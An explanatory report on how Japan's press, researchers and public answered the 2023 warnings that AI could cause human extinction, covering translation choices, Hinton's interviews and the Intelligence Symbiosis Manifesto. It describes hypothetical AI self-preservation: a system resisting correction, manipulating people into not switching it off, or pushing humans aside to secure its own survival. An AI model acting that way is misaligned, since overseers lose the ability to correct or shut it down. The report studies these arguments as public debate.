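# How Japan's media and public responded to warnings of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

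## What were the warnings, and what did Japan already believe about dangerous AI?

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies warned that the technology might one day cause human extinction. The warnings came from abroad, and Japan already had its own way of discussing dangerous machines. Since the early 2010s, Japanese writers had linked the subject to 2045, the year computers would supposedly overtake people.

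### The warnings of 2023

The warnings began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from an AI-focused nonprofit. It called for every laboratory to pause, publicly and verifiably, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to last at least six months, with a government moratorium if the companies could not agree on one quickly. The letter is dated 22 March. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI rests, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, his institute in Quebec. Elon Musk also signed, and the letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It does not use the word "extinction". Its signatories raised propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation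 in a single paragraph, so a newspaper could report the letter accurately without mentioning human survival. The institute offered translations in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not Japanese.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google at the start of May. He said he was leaving so he could speak more freely about AI's potential harms, as Kevin Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) for the New York Times.

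On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the extinction statement. It is a single 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Neither LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, nor Meta's other leaders had signed on the day of release.

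The first fifty signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include four researchers at Chinese institutions and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, but nobody with a listed Japanese affiliation. Hundreds more people signed below them, so this doesn't show that nobody at a Japanese institution signed, but Japanese reporters had no leading signatory at a Japanese university or company to turn to.

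Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short. People who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about remedies, could still sign it, and a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. But the single sentence gave no mechanism, date or policy, so anyone who reported it had to supply those from elsewhere.

### The argument and its terms

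The reasoning behind the statement is roughly as follows. Companies train modern AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and even the builders understand poorly how the resulting systems work. They can reward behaviour they like, but they cannot confirm that a system has acquired the aim they intended rather than a similar one. In a weak system the mistake does little harm, because people notice it and retrain the system or switch it off. Those remedies may fail with a system more capable than people at planning, persuasion and engineering. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so such a system would have both a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so. People could then lose control for good and die out as a side effect, without any malice on the machine's part. The signatories of the pause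 letter raised a similar concern when they asked whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Sceptics doubt the premises. Some of those Roose described thought the technology too immature to threaten anyone's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. He added that researchers who expect upheaval sometimes do not explain how it would happen.

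Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (汎用人工知能), is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence (超知能) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In the usual account of how superintelligence would arise, given in Kwansei Gakuin University's newsletter *WEEKLY NEWS* (2016), a machine more intelligent than people designs a better one, which designs a better one again, until humans look like plants or rocks beside it. The singularity (シンギュラリティ) is the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda (2014) combined the two ideas in *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* ("The wonder and threat of the coming singularity and superintelligence"), defining the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses the intellectual capacity of all humanity combined and calling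 such AI superintelligence. He noted that many put the moment around 2045. The argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on the singularity or that date, and requires only a system that people cannot correct.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, supplied the year in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which appeared in Japanese in 2007. He extended Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip doubles every year or two, into a general law of exponential progress. Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) quotes the key passage in *編集にあたって*, the editor's introduction to a special issue of the Japanese computing society's magazine. Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that the intelligence created in one year, at a cost of about a trillion dollars, would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence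 when he wrote. Each thousand dollars spent would therefore match all human intelligence. The calculation covers computing power but not what goals the machines would have, which is where the extinction argument begins.

### The 2045 framing in Japan

Matsuda did much to bring the 2045 date to general readers. In July 2012 he introduced Kurzweil's forecast in *技術的特異点* ("The technological singularity"), a short article for a science museum, and called the view "super-optimistic". His pocket paperback *2045年問題* (2013), "The 2045 Problem", followed in January 2013 with the subtitle "the day computers surpass humankind". The title follows the pattern of 2000年問題, the Japanese name for the millennium bug, and so presents the subject as a problem with a due date. The chapter headings that NIFS, a Japanese research institute, lists on its library pages go from the year 2045 to HAL, *The Terminator*,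 *Ghost in the Shell* and *The Matrix*, and then to the speed of supercomputers. Matsuda's conference paper *2045年問題* (2014) set out his priorities more plainly. He wrote that the pressing effect of AI was unemployment, which would this time reach office workers as well as drivers. Near the end, he mentioned machines ruling or destroying people as one guess about the world after 2045, alongside Kurzweil's hope that people would upload their minds and live for ever. Matsuda did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He expected industrial civilisation to run out of resources and collapse unless humanity changed into something greater, and he feared that an AI given Western or Chinese values would put Japan at a disadvantage. In an article for Univ-Journal, a university news site, he warned that countries which missed this revolution would become developing countries.

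The idea took a couple of years to spread. Tsukamoto wrote in October 2014 that the singularity was fairly familiar in the West but not well known in Japan, and complained that the Japanese government's long-term science strategy ignored it. In November 2015, a writer for the advertising company Dentsu judged in Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) that recognition of the number 2045 had probably risen fast within about a year. Both are impressions from people interested in the topic. The book chapter *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢* (2021) ("Changing social views and dreams of AI, robots and cyborgs") provides the closest thing to a measurement, a count of articles in three national newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Asahi and the Nikkei. Articles containing the Japanese term for artificial intelligence climbed steeply from 2014, peaked in 2018 and declined from 2019. The count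 shows when the press took up AI, but because it covers all AI news, it doesn't show how much of the coverage concerned the singularity, 2045 or machines overtaking people.

Japanese writers who discussed 2045 mostly focused on work and industry. The think tank NIRA asked five experts about it in *人工知能の近未来* (2015) ("The near future of AI"). The introduction described both hope for a new era and fear of humanity's end, and noted that most of the five took the matter calmly. The mathematician Noriko Arai discussed white-collar jobs. Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, argued that AI remains a tool because it pursues whatever purpose people set. He found the scenario of AI building AI implausible and urged Japan to win the industrial competition. Estimates of how many jobs AI could replace strengthened fears about work. Yasutaka Ueda, in *人工知能の進化がもたらす「おそ松さん」の価値観と生き方*,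 a university paper on life after the singularity, cited an estimate that AI could replace 49% of Japan's workforce, compared with 47% in the United States and 35% in Britain. The economist Isamu Yamamoto (2019), in *ＡＩと雇用（下） 業務高度化通じ競争力向上*, a Nikkei column on AI and employment, countered that the best-known forecast of this kind assumed everyone in an occupation did the same tasks, and that the figure fell to around 10% when researchers used data on what individual workers do. According to FPCJ's *AI and Humans* (2017), a digest of Japanese magazines, the University of Tokyo professor Kuniyoshi Sakai said in the monthly Chuokoron that claims about 2045 had "no scientific basis".

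A few Japanese writers did discuss the problem of control. Tsukamoto told NIRA that an AI might by some chance become malicious, and proposed wearable computers as a way to keep it under the command of human brains. Hatano's law school essay *SINGULARITYと法* (2016) ("Singularity and law") defined the 2045 problem as the arrival of AI that gains autonomy and escapes human rule. Hatano also considered the objection that engineers could build a "friendly" AI and manage its risks as they manage those of cars. He replied that product safety works because manufacturers can foresee most hazards, which they can't do for an AI that improves itself inside a black box. Even if its makers once succeeded in making it friendly, nothing guarantees that it would stay so. This is close to the argument made in 2023. Hatano offered little remedy beyond the hope that a superior intelligence might be curious enough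 about people to watch them and not wipe them out at once. One essay in a regional law school's journal isn't evidence of a national debate, but it shows that the extinction argument had appeared in Japan before the statement.

### Two words for extinction

Japanese writers have two nouns for what the statement calls extinction. 絶滅 (*zetsumetsu*) is the biological term, used in the standard phrase for an endangered species, and means none are left. 滅亡 (*metsubō*) suggests ruin or downfall, and people use it for dynasties, states and civilisations as well as humankind. In the passage Hatano quotes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots' order to exterminate humanity uses 絶滅. In *シンギュラリティ*, a popular guide to the singularity, Yoji Kozaki (2018) asks in a chapter heading whether paradise or 滅亡 lies beyond it.

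滅亡, the looser word, can describe a catastrophe that people survive. Matsuda used the related verb 滅びる for an industrial civilisation that falls back into the Stone Age, and had to add "completely" when he meant the death of everyone. A reader who sees 滅亡 in a headline about AI may therefore picture the end of an age, whereas 絶滅 means the end of the species. The English sentence of 2023 can only have the second meaning.

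When that sentence reached Japan, many readers already expected machines to overtake people in 2045 and thought the problem to prepare for was the effect on work. One question is whether the warnings revived this view by attaching famous names to an old forecast, or replaced it with concern about a danger that has no fixed date and centers on control. *デジタルテクノロジーとのさらなる共生に向けて* ("Towards further coexistence with digital technology"), a chapter of a 2024 white paper from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, still mentions a forecast of the singularity for 2045 or sooner. The other question is whether warnings of extinction changed the government's plan to spread AI quickly through light regulation, public investment and voluntary guidance.

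## How did Japanese media report the extinction statement of 2023?

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. GIGAZINE, a Japanese site that summarises a lot of English-language technology news, reported it the next day under a headline that put the number of signatories above 350. One report on a specialist site is weak evidence about the Japanese media in general. This section has no comparable reports from the public broadcaster NHK, the Asahi, Yomiuri, Mainichi and Nikkei newspapers, the news agencies Kyodo and Jiji, ITmedia, or the Japanese editions of WIRED and MIT Technology Review. It is therefore an open question how those outlets worded their headlines, whether they asked a Japanese expert to comment, and how they covered the pause letter two months earlier.

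### How the story travelled

GIGAZINE's writer probably drew on American coverage and not only on the Center for AI Safety's press release. The figure in GIGAZINE's headline, more than 350, appears in Roose's report for the New York Times, but the release gave no total. Boyle (2023) wrote of "dozens of specialists" in *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts*, for the French news agency AFP. GIGAZINE's writer could also have counted the names on the Center's list. An archived copy from 31 May has about 370.

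Roose described the 350 signatories as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, but they also included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the musician Grimes, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. Journalists who take a figure from another report are likely to take its description too. A Japanese journalist who translated Roose's sentence faithfully would have overstated the number of AI specialists, while a translation of Boyle's would have given too few signatories. Either journalist would have had to check the list to notice the error.

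The English accounts also differ on when the danger arises. In its release, the Center for AI Safety attributed the risk to "advanced, future AI systems". The headlines on both news stories describe the risk in the present tense. Roose's first sentence adds that this might happen "one day", but Boyle's opening has no such phrase and soon turns to ChatGPT, its essays and poems, and the rush of investment that followed. A reader of Boyle's story could easily have thought the warning was about the chatbot on their office computer.

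The release contained little beyond the sentence and the names. Hendrycks, the Center's director, said people needed to talk about AI as nuclear scientists had talked among themselves before the first atomic bomb, and the Center quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer. The Center also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Hendrycks acknowledged more immediate risks, including malicious use and misinformation, and called for the kind of global cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war. The nuclear comparison gave Japanese editors an obvious local angle, since G7 leaders had met in Hiroshima earlier that month.

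The Center did not explain in its release how an AI would cause extinction. Even a complete and exact Japanese translation would have given readers a list of eminent people who were worried, but no argument to evaluate. Readers who already associated dangerous AI with 2045 could have relied on that older story for an explanation, but a headline count can't show whether they did.

Japanese writers have to translate "extinction" as either 絶滅 or the looser 滅亡. Choosing 滅亡 could leave readers with a milder claim, even if the rest of the translation was correct.

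### Why translated news contains little local argument

News agencies work similarly on a larger scale. Kyodo and Jiji supply newsrooms across Japan, so a single translated dispatch can appear in many papers. The time difference also encourages translation. Morning in New York is late evening in Tokyo, so an editor who wants the story for the next day has time to translate it but little time to find a professor who will comment.

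This makes reporting fast and keeps it close to its source, but it also means that the people quoted are the ones an American or French reporter happened to call. The sceptics in Roose's article would reach Japan by the same route as the people they disagreed with. A Japanese reader could follow the dispute and still not know what a researcher in Tokyo or Osaka thought of it. The statement's brevity made this more likely, because a news desk could translate all 22 words and have a finished story.

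The number of independent reports is hard to judge because of the way news is distributed in Japan. According to the Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2025), a country profile from the journalism research centre at Oxford, the total circulation of the country's daily newspapers fell from 53 million in 2004 to 26 million in 2024. Many publishers adapted slowly to the internet, partly to protect their print business, and aggregators such as Yahoo! News and LINE News now largely control access to news online. The same translated dispatch can appear there under several publishers' names, so ten Japanese pages about the extinction statement may be the work of two or three translators.

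### The signatories in Japan

Japanese reporters who wanted a local voice could have found one on the list itself. No one at a Japanese institution was among the first fifty signatories, but the archived copy from 31 May has seven further down:

- Ryota Kanai, chief executive of the Tokyo company Araya
- Satoshi Kurihara, professor at Keio University
- Koichi Takahashi, distinguished visiting professor at Keio
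- Yoshihiko Nakamura, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo
- Takafumi Matsumaru, professor of bio-robotics at Waseda University
- Kazuhiko Shibuya, professor at Globiz Professional University
- Hiroshi Yamakawa, chairperson of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit that promotes building AGI modelled on the brain

A later copy of the Center for AI Safety's list adds Rafal Rzepka, an assistant professor at Hokkaido University. These eight are all at institutions in Japan, whatever their nationality. The count excludes people with Japanese names at foreign universities, such as Seiji Isotani, whom the Center listed as a visiting professor at Harvard.

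The seven were easy to miss. Kanai's was the 95th name, and the other six were more than 250 names down the list. The Center listed affiliations but not countries, so a reporter who searched the page for "Japan" would have found only Shibuya, whose listed affiliation includes the word. The archived copy of the list dates from 15:07 GMT on 31 May (00:07 on 1 June in Tokyo), so some of the seven may have been added after the first Japanese reports came out.

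Still, by the start of June a Japanese newspaper could have called a professor at Keio or Waseda and asked why he had signed. A search of the archives would be most useful for finding out whether any did. A signature on one sentence doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is or what he wants done about it, and an interview would have supplied the argument that the release lacked.

### What Japanese editors were worried about

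Japanese editors already had plenty of AI news when the statement came out, much of it domestic, such as offices and schools working out rules for ChatGPT. At a symposium that year, the senior managing director of 放送文化基金, a foundation that supports broadcasting, said that reports about generative AI and ChatGPT had suddenly multiplied. He thought AI could do a great deal for journalism and programme-making, but feared it could also unsettle the norms of both, according to the account the foundation later published (放送文化基金, 2025).

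The newspaper industry had set out its fears in more detail on 17 May, two days before the Hiroshima summit opened. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association (2023) first warned of disorder in public debate. It argued that chatbots answer fluently but are often wrong, and that people would believe them. People could also use AI to flood the internet with disinformation or political manipulation, or to combine several newspapers' articles into a new one with a few words changed. The association pointed out that blogs by unknown authors already ranked near the top of search results. It warned that if this continued, society would become unstable and democracy would suffer.

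The association next raised privacy. Japanese law generally forbids collecting sensitive personal information without consent, yet developers train their models on huge amounts of online text that probably contains some. The association noted that Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over personal data at the end of March, and complained that Japanese law was unclear about what happens when a chatbot discloses such information in an answer. It then turned to copyright and AI companies' unauthorised use of news articles. In the English version, *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023), the association added that laws had not kept up with the technology and that developers disclosed too little about it.

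The association's opinion covered only concerns connected with the press, so it is not surprising that it didn't discuss human survival. Newspapers also had a commercial reason to dwell on copyright. But the opinion does show which dangers Japanese publishers had already thought through when the extinction statement arrived. They could explain how disinformation that began with a false answer could end up damaging democracy, and could illustrate this with websites their readers used. The 22-word statement gave Japanese editors no similar explanation of how AI could cause extinction. If a summary also left out Hendrycks's remarks about misinformation and misuse, readers would have had little reason to connect his warning with their own newspaper's warning about disinformation.

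In April 2024 the Yomiuri and the telecommunications company NTT issued a much darker warning. They declared that unrestrained AI could, in the worst case, bring down democracy and social order and lead to war, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan NTT and Yomiuri*. They blamed systems that attract attention without regard for morality or accuracy. The declaration takes the publishers' argument of May 2023 much further. In this account, people cause the catastrophe by losing the ability to agree on facts, whereas in the extinction argument the machine itself can no longer be corrected. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, took its account of the declaration from the Wall Street Journal.

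### Studies of Japanese coverage

There appears to be no content analysis of how Japanese newspapers covered the 2023 warnings, and the closest research comes from before and after that year. *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, the 2021 book chapter that counted newspaper articles about AI, came out before ChatGPT. It described the coverage as part of a third AI boom, following booms in the late 1950s and 1960s and in the 1980s, and noted that the word "boom" implies passing interest. It predicted that AI would keep spreading even as the number of articles fell.

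Maruyama's *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* covers the national AI plan that the Japanese cabinet approved in 2025. By counting words in newspaper editorials, Maruyama found a strong focus on national strategy, economic growth and geopolitical competition, along with persistent concern about AI's risks and malicious use. Editorials about a government plan will tend to discuss national strategy, and concern about "risks" could cover anything from forged videos to extinction. The study can't be used to determine how the same newspapers viewed the extinction statement two years earlier.

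Researchers could fill much of the gap with a small study. They could search the newspapers' databases for articles from March to June 2023 that mention AI together with 絶滅 or 滅亡, then record which ones translated foreign reports and which quoted someone in Japan.

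## How were the pioneers' warnings presented, and how did Japanese researchers answer?

The extinction statement did not explain how AI could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton could explain this to reporters, but how much of his explanation reached Japanese readers depended on who questioned him. A translated agency report from May 2023 dealt mostly with jobs and disinformation. Two Japanese newspapers that later interviewed Hinton themselves reported his warnings about machines taking control.

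### Hinton in the Japanese press

Jiji carried the agency report on 9 May 2023, eight days after the New York Times published its interview with Hinton. The page for AFP-Jiji's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of the tech's dangers* (2023) has an edited Japanese translation followed by the English original. The Japanese text starts with Hinton's general warning of serious risks to society and humanity. It then covers the race between technology companies, lost jobs, disinformation and misuse by malicious people, and returns to jobs and to fake text and pictures that leave the public unsure what is true. Loss of control comes up only in the last sentence, after a paragraph on the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. He said scientists should not extend the work until they can judge it controllable.

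The English report covers the topics in much the same order. But AFPBB News, which translated and edited it, left out a passage in which Hinton said that AI systems were already eclipsing human intelligence in some ways and that what goes on inside them might be "a lot better than what is going on in the brain". The worry about control rests on that premise, since people can usually correct a machine that is less capable than they are. Without it, the last sentence reads like an engineer's caution about a new aircraft. The editors were probably saving space, as they also cut Google's reply and a paragraph about how the systems had grown since 2022.

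Later in 2023 Hinton answered written questions from the Yomiuri. The blogger neverjp (2023) reposted the interview in *Fear of AI social domination*, in rough English with the opening in Japanese. This time the interview began with the issue of control. Hinton said that generative AI could exceed human intelligence and dominate human society, and that AI superior to people in many ways might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, well before 2045. He said that people had no experience of dealing with anything cleverer than themselves and did not know how to respond.

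The Japanese opening of the Yomiuri interview describes Hinton's fear of machines with the verb 支配する, to rule or dominate. The word is frightening, but unlike 絶滅 (extinction) or even 滅亡 (downfall), it doesn't suggest that humanity would come to an end. Most of the interview then concerned what people might do with AI. Hinton expected authoritarian governments to target individual voters with disinformation, and elections were approaching in Taiwan and the United States. He proposed making it a crime to create or possess fake videos, as it is with counterfeit money. He said weapons equipped with AI would make it easier for rich countries to invade poor ones. He also expected automation to widen the gap between rich and poor, though he saw benefits in medicine and earthquake prediction. He wanted safety screening under an international framework and a slower development race, but doubted that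 governments would manage either while companies and countries competed.

Nikkei's interview of March 2024 came closer to the argument behind the extinction statement. PeerJ's *"The Godfather of AI" Hinton*, a short second-hand summary in English that links to Nikkei's Chinese edition, gives the main steps. An AI given a very large goal, such as dealing with climate change, might conclude that humanity is the problem. Competition between AI systems would also make them more sophisticated, and a sophisticated system might manipulate people into not switching it off. The AI in this example pursues the goal that people gave it, rather than rebelling or developing a desire for power, which makes the example a useful test for the Japanese replies.

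Hinton also told Nikkei that weapons able to find and kill people on their own might appear within ten years. He thought countries might restrict them only after a disaster, as they had restricted chemical weapons after the First World War. The comparison makes sense for weapons but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to agree on restrictions afterward.

A newspaper's own interview would naturally include more of Hinton's reasoning than a translated dispatch about his resignation, so the contrast doesn't show that Japanese editors changed their minds about the danger. Three texts, two of them second-hand, are also weak evidence about the press as a whole. The newspapers' archives would show whether the issue of control stayed near the top of the coverage when Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and how much space editors gave to Yoshua Bengio's warnings and Yann LeCun's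 dissent.

### The first answers from Japanese researchers

Japan's AI researchers spoke collectively through the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), which published a message on large generative models, the systems behind ChatGPT and the popular image generators, on 25 April 2023. This was about midway between the pause letter and the extinction statement. Because the message came before the statement, it can't show how the society received the claim that AI might cause human extinction.

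Three weeks later, Ichikawa (2023), a policy researcher at Hitotsubashi University, did connect ChatGPT with the older fear. In *第四次 AIブーム（ChatGPT）による世界の AIガバナンス制度の進化* ("The evolution of the world's AI governance systems in the fourth AI boom"), Ichikawa observed that public unease and distrust about a future AGI were rising "again" (再度). Ichikawa expected the technology to contribute a great deal to economic growth and did not call for a halt, but also warned in the paper's overview of possible risks to human society.

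The clearest early answer to the idea of a pause came from the president of the institute for communications and electronics engineers, who issued a statement on generative AI on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. In *About So-called "Generative AI"*, Kawazoe (2023) wrote that it was undesirable to stop research and innovation "unthinkingly" (闇雲に, blindly or at random), and that researchers should anticipate the consequences of their work, follow the consensus of society and carry on. Kawazoe mentioned neither the pause letter nor extinction, but few people in 2023 were proposing to stop AI research for reasons other than the letter's.

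Kawazoe objected to an unthinking halt, which left room for a considered one. He also wrote that the institute would ultimately follow the conclusions of social and policy discussion, so it had committed in advance to respecting a pause if Japanese society decided on one. The weak point in his position is the duty to anticipate consequences. That rule is sensible for technologies that engineers understand, but he did not consider whether AI was one of them. Those who called for a pause thought nobody, including the developers, could foresee what the next systems would do. If they were right, researchers could not meet Kawazoe's condition for continuing, though a halt would have delayed useful work needlessly if they were wrong.

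### Matsuo's order of priorities

Yutaka Matsuo, the deep-learning researcher who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, had the chance to discuss the danger at length in April 2024, at a roundtable titled "Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?" for the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine. Masakazu Toyoda, the foundation's chairman, opened by saying that some people thought generative AI could bring a crisis for human civilisation and compared it to the nuclear bomb. He then asked his three guests what the singularity would mean for humanity and for Japan.

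Matsuo wanted to talk about the many industries where existing AI could raise productivity. He preferred not to start with the singularity because he thought it would take the conversation off course. When Toyoda turned to the disadvantages, Matsuo said researchers needed to clarify what data the models learn from, and to develop guardrails against output that could lead to danger or discrimination.

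None of this amounts to a denial that AI could become very powerful. Matsuo told the roundtable that he expected several more major breakthroughs. Two years later, at a Tokyo technology fair in April 2026, he said that versatile AI with human-level intelligence would arrive "sooner or later" and that society should use it in a beneficial way. The Yomiuri covered the fair, and Asia News Network republished its report as *SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026* (2026). In 2015 Matsuo had found the scenario of AI building AI implausible. His forecast seems to have become bolder since then, but his practical advice has not changed.

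There is a good case for that advice. Engineers can measure whether a chatbot discriminates and test a repair, but nobody can do either with a superintelligence that does not exist. The advice also suits Japan's position. Matsuo described the country as completely behind in digital technology and dependent on foreign products, and a country in that position has more say over how its own companies use AI than over what American laboratories train.

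Guardrails of the kind Matsuo described depend on people staying in charge. Developers examine what a system produces, decide which answers are unacceptable and train or filter them out. But Hinton described to Nikkei a system that influences the people checking it. His climate example also counters Matsuo's 2015 argument that AI remains a tool because it pursues whatever purpose people set. The machine in that example pursues the purpose it was given, and the danger comes from how it does so. Matsuo could reply that no sensible person would give a machine such a broad goal without limiting the means. The disagreement would then be about whether developers can state such limits completely and check that a system cleverer than they are has accepted them. Research on guardrails might help with the checking, but success at stopping offensive answers would be weak evidence that anyone had solved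 that problem.

Matsuo has professional reasons to be interested in what AI can do for business. The biography in his slides for a December 2023 talk, 生成AIの進展と活用可能性 ("The progress of generative AI and its potential uses"), lists posts including outside director of the technology investor SoftBank Group since 2019 and head of the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017. He planned to cover the state of generative AI, government responses to it, how companies should act, and new kinds of science. By the 2026 fair, his laboratory had produced 42 start-ups and he was aiming for 100 a year. Readers who know only Matsuo's view have heard from someone whose work depends on AI spreading, though this doesn't make his argument wrong, and researchers who worry about extinction also have careers and organisations of their own.

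Other senior scientists also put present harms first. In February 2025 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, issued recommendations for a society that accepts and uses generative AI. The council wrote in its summary that the technology was advancing at an accelerating pace and might one day reach an intellectual level at which it coexists with people. Its list of risks began with false output, fraud, the manipulation of public opinion and leaks of confidential information, and went on to copyright, defamation and threats to the arts. The council evidently considered human-level AI possible, but it cited that prospect as a reason why the technology mattered and drew its list of risks from problems that users already had.

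Junichi Tsujii, who became head of a national AI research centre in 2015, took a darker view of the stakes. In a 2024 essay for Japio, Japan's patent information organisation, he wrote that people increasingly saw AI as a technology with promise and danger on the scale of nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He was describing a change in opinion, and the comparison leaves open whether the danger comes from AI itself or from its owners. Still, the head of a government laboratory is unlikely to have repeated it to patent specialists if he thought it absurd.

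### Yamakawa and the "colleague" proposal

On 19 June 2025 The Japan Times ran a column about Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, who thought AI safety depended on a friendly partnership between people and machines. NDTV also published the column in India, as *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*. Yamakawa had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, and he is a director of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group that works on making AI systems' aims match what people intend. The word "colleague" was the columnist's, and it suggests a somewhat cosier relationship than Yamakawa had in mind.

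Yamakawa's *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) is a one-sentence declaration with a longer explanation. Signatories declare that humanity's best chance of a lasting future lies in symbiosis between different kinds of intelligence, with people and AIs looking after each other's well-being and preventing catastrophe. The form resembles that of the extinction statement, but Yamakawa included a remedy. In the explanation, he wrote of a "non-negligible risk of catastrophic outcomes" and warned that one-sided control may stop working as AI becomes more general and autonomous.

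Yamakawa gave the argument in more detail at a meeting in Tokyo that July. According to the organisers' *1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he claimed that superintelligence had become unavoidable because AI was beginning to develop AI. People would struggle to control it fully, and it might push them aside to secure its own survival or some other intermediate goal. Humanity also faced dangers of its own making, such as nuclear weapons, and friendly AIs could help manage those weapons and keep society stable. He concluded that people would have a better chance of surviving in partnership with AIs than alone.

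Yamakawa proposed four lines of work. Researchers would look for ways to guide AIs towards an ethics of their own that favours humanity. An "immune system" of other AIs would watch for rogue ones and restrain them. An international framework would commit people and AIs to each other's defence. Decentralised human organisations that AIs trust would help lead a transition from human-led government to shared government, and then to AI-led government. That last stage seems to differ from the equal partnership described in the column.

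An early commenter on the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require people to solve alignment or control first, since otherwise the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic. Another commenter defended Yamakawa, saying that he wanted more work on alignment and control and did not assume the relationship would be equal, since he accepted that there was a limit to what people could offer an almighty machine. This commenter saw the plan as a search for good outcomes in cases where control has failed but the AI is not wholly hostile.

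That defence makes the proposal more modest and easier to believe, but the difficulty remains in each part of the plan. To guide an AI towards a favourable ethics, researchers must be able to tell whether it has formed one or has only learned to sound as if it had. An immune system works if most AIs are well disposed and the rogue is not much stronger than the rest. The stronger side also needs a reason to keep a treaty. When someone at the meeting asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa suggested that machines might learn from the robustness and redundancy that living societies have built up over long periods. That might give an AI a reason to study people, but it is less clear that the AI would have a reason to protect them after it had finished.

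But if control is as hard as Yamakawa's critics say, and companies keep building more capable systems anyway, some plan for the period after control fails seems better than none. This may be why Roman Yampolskiy signed *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people will be unable to control superintelligence. The early signatories on another copy also include Shunichi Amari, a pioneer of the mathematics of neural networks; the Kyoto University roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi; and a science fiction writer. The columnist counted dozens of names within days, which shows that Yamakawa had support, but they are far too few to represent Japanese AI researchers as a whole.

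Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on shogi, or Japanese chess, signed almost by reflex. He told the July meeting that he had grown up with Astro Boy, Osamu Tezuka's robot hero, and had made it a personal goal to build him. Some of his colleagues insist that AI is only a tool and that talk of symbiosis therefore makes no sense. Matsubara answered that Astro Boy was both a tool for human happiness and a companion.

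Shogi was his real-life example. People looked down on shogi programs and the researchers who wrote them while the programs were weak, and researchers received threats once the programs began to challenge professional players. Programs now beat every human player, and professionals study with them. Sota Fujii, the first player to hold eight major titles at once, built a powerful computer to study with, and his success has brought the game more attention than ever.

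Matsubara's shogi example is a good answer to anyone who thinks people lose their purpose as soon as a machine outdoes them. But a shogi program cannot act beyond the board, and it has no goal that staying switched on would help it achieve. The extinction argument is about systems that differ in both respects. Matsubara showed that people can live happily with a superior tool, which is closer to Matsuo's view of AI than to Yamakawa's fear of betrayal.

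The speakers also discussed why more people had not signed. People who expect AI to surpass human ability very quickly find symbiosis unrealistic and worry more about domination. This was the only reason discussed that bears on whether the plan would work. Employees of AI companies may agree in private but find it hard to say so, because their employers describe AI as a tool that enriches people's lives. Matsubara thought the idea of humans as rulers of the world was deeply held in Christian cultures and made an equal relationship with AI hard to accept. A panellist who writes about AI risk under the name bioshok suspected a more basic fear of meeting something cleverer than ourselves.

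### Passive or dismissive?

The cultural argument turns up often. A Professor Kurihara told the magazine FRIDAY that the Christian world sees technology as a tool and resists AI that acts on its own, while Japan has long treated robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robot cat from the future, as friends. He expected Japan to become the site of a grand experiment with autonomous AI robots. He is very probably Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, who signed the extinction statement. If so, he was looking forward to the robots even though he thought extinction from AI deserved the world's attention.

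In the manifesto, Yamakawa presents this tradition as something Japan can offer the world. But in an online comment on why Japan tends to be passive about existential risk from AI, he wrote that polytheism and AI-friendly anime encourage people to see machines as partners and so to underestimate the danger. Both views could be true, since a culture that easily imagines living with robots may find it harder to imagine robots going wrong. But Yamakawa offered no measurements, and Japanese readers also knew stories about dangerous machines. Matsuda's book on 2045 had already included HAL and *The Terminator*.

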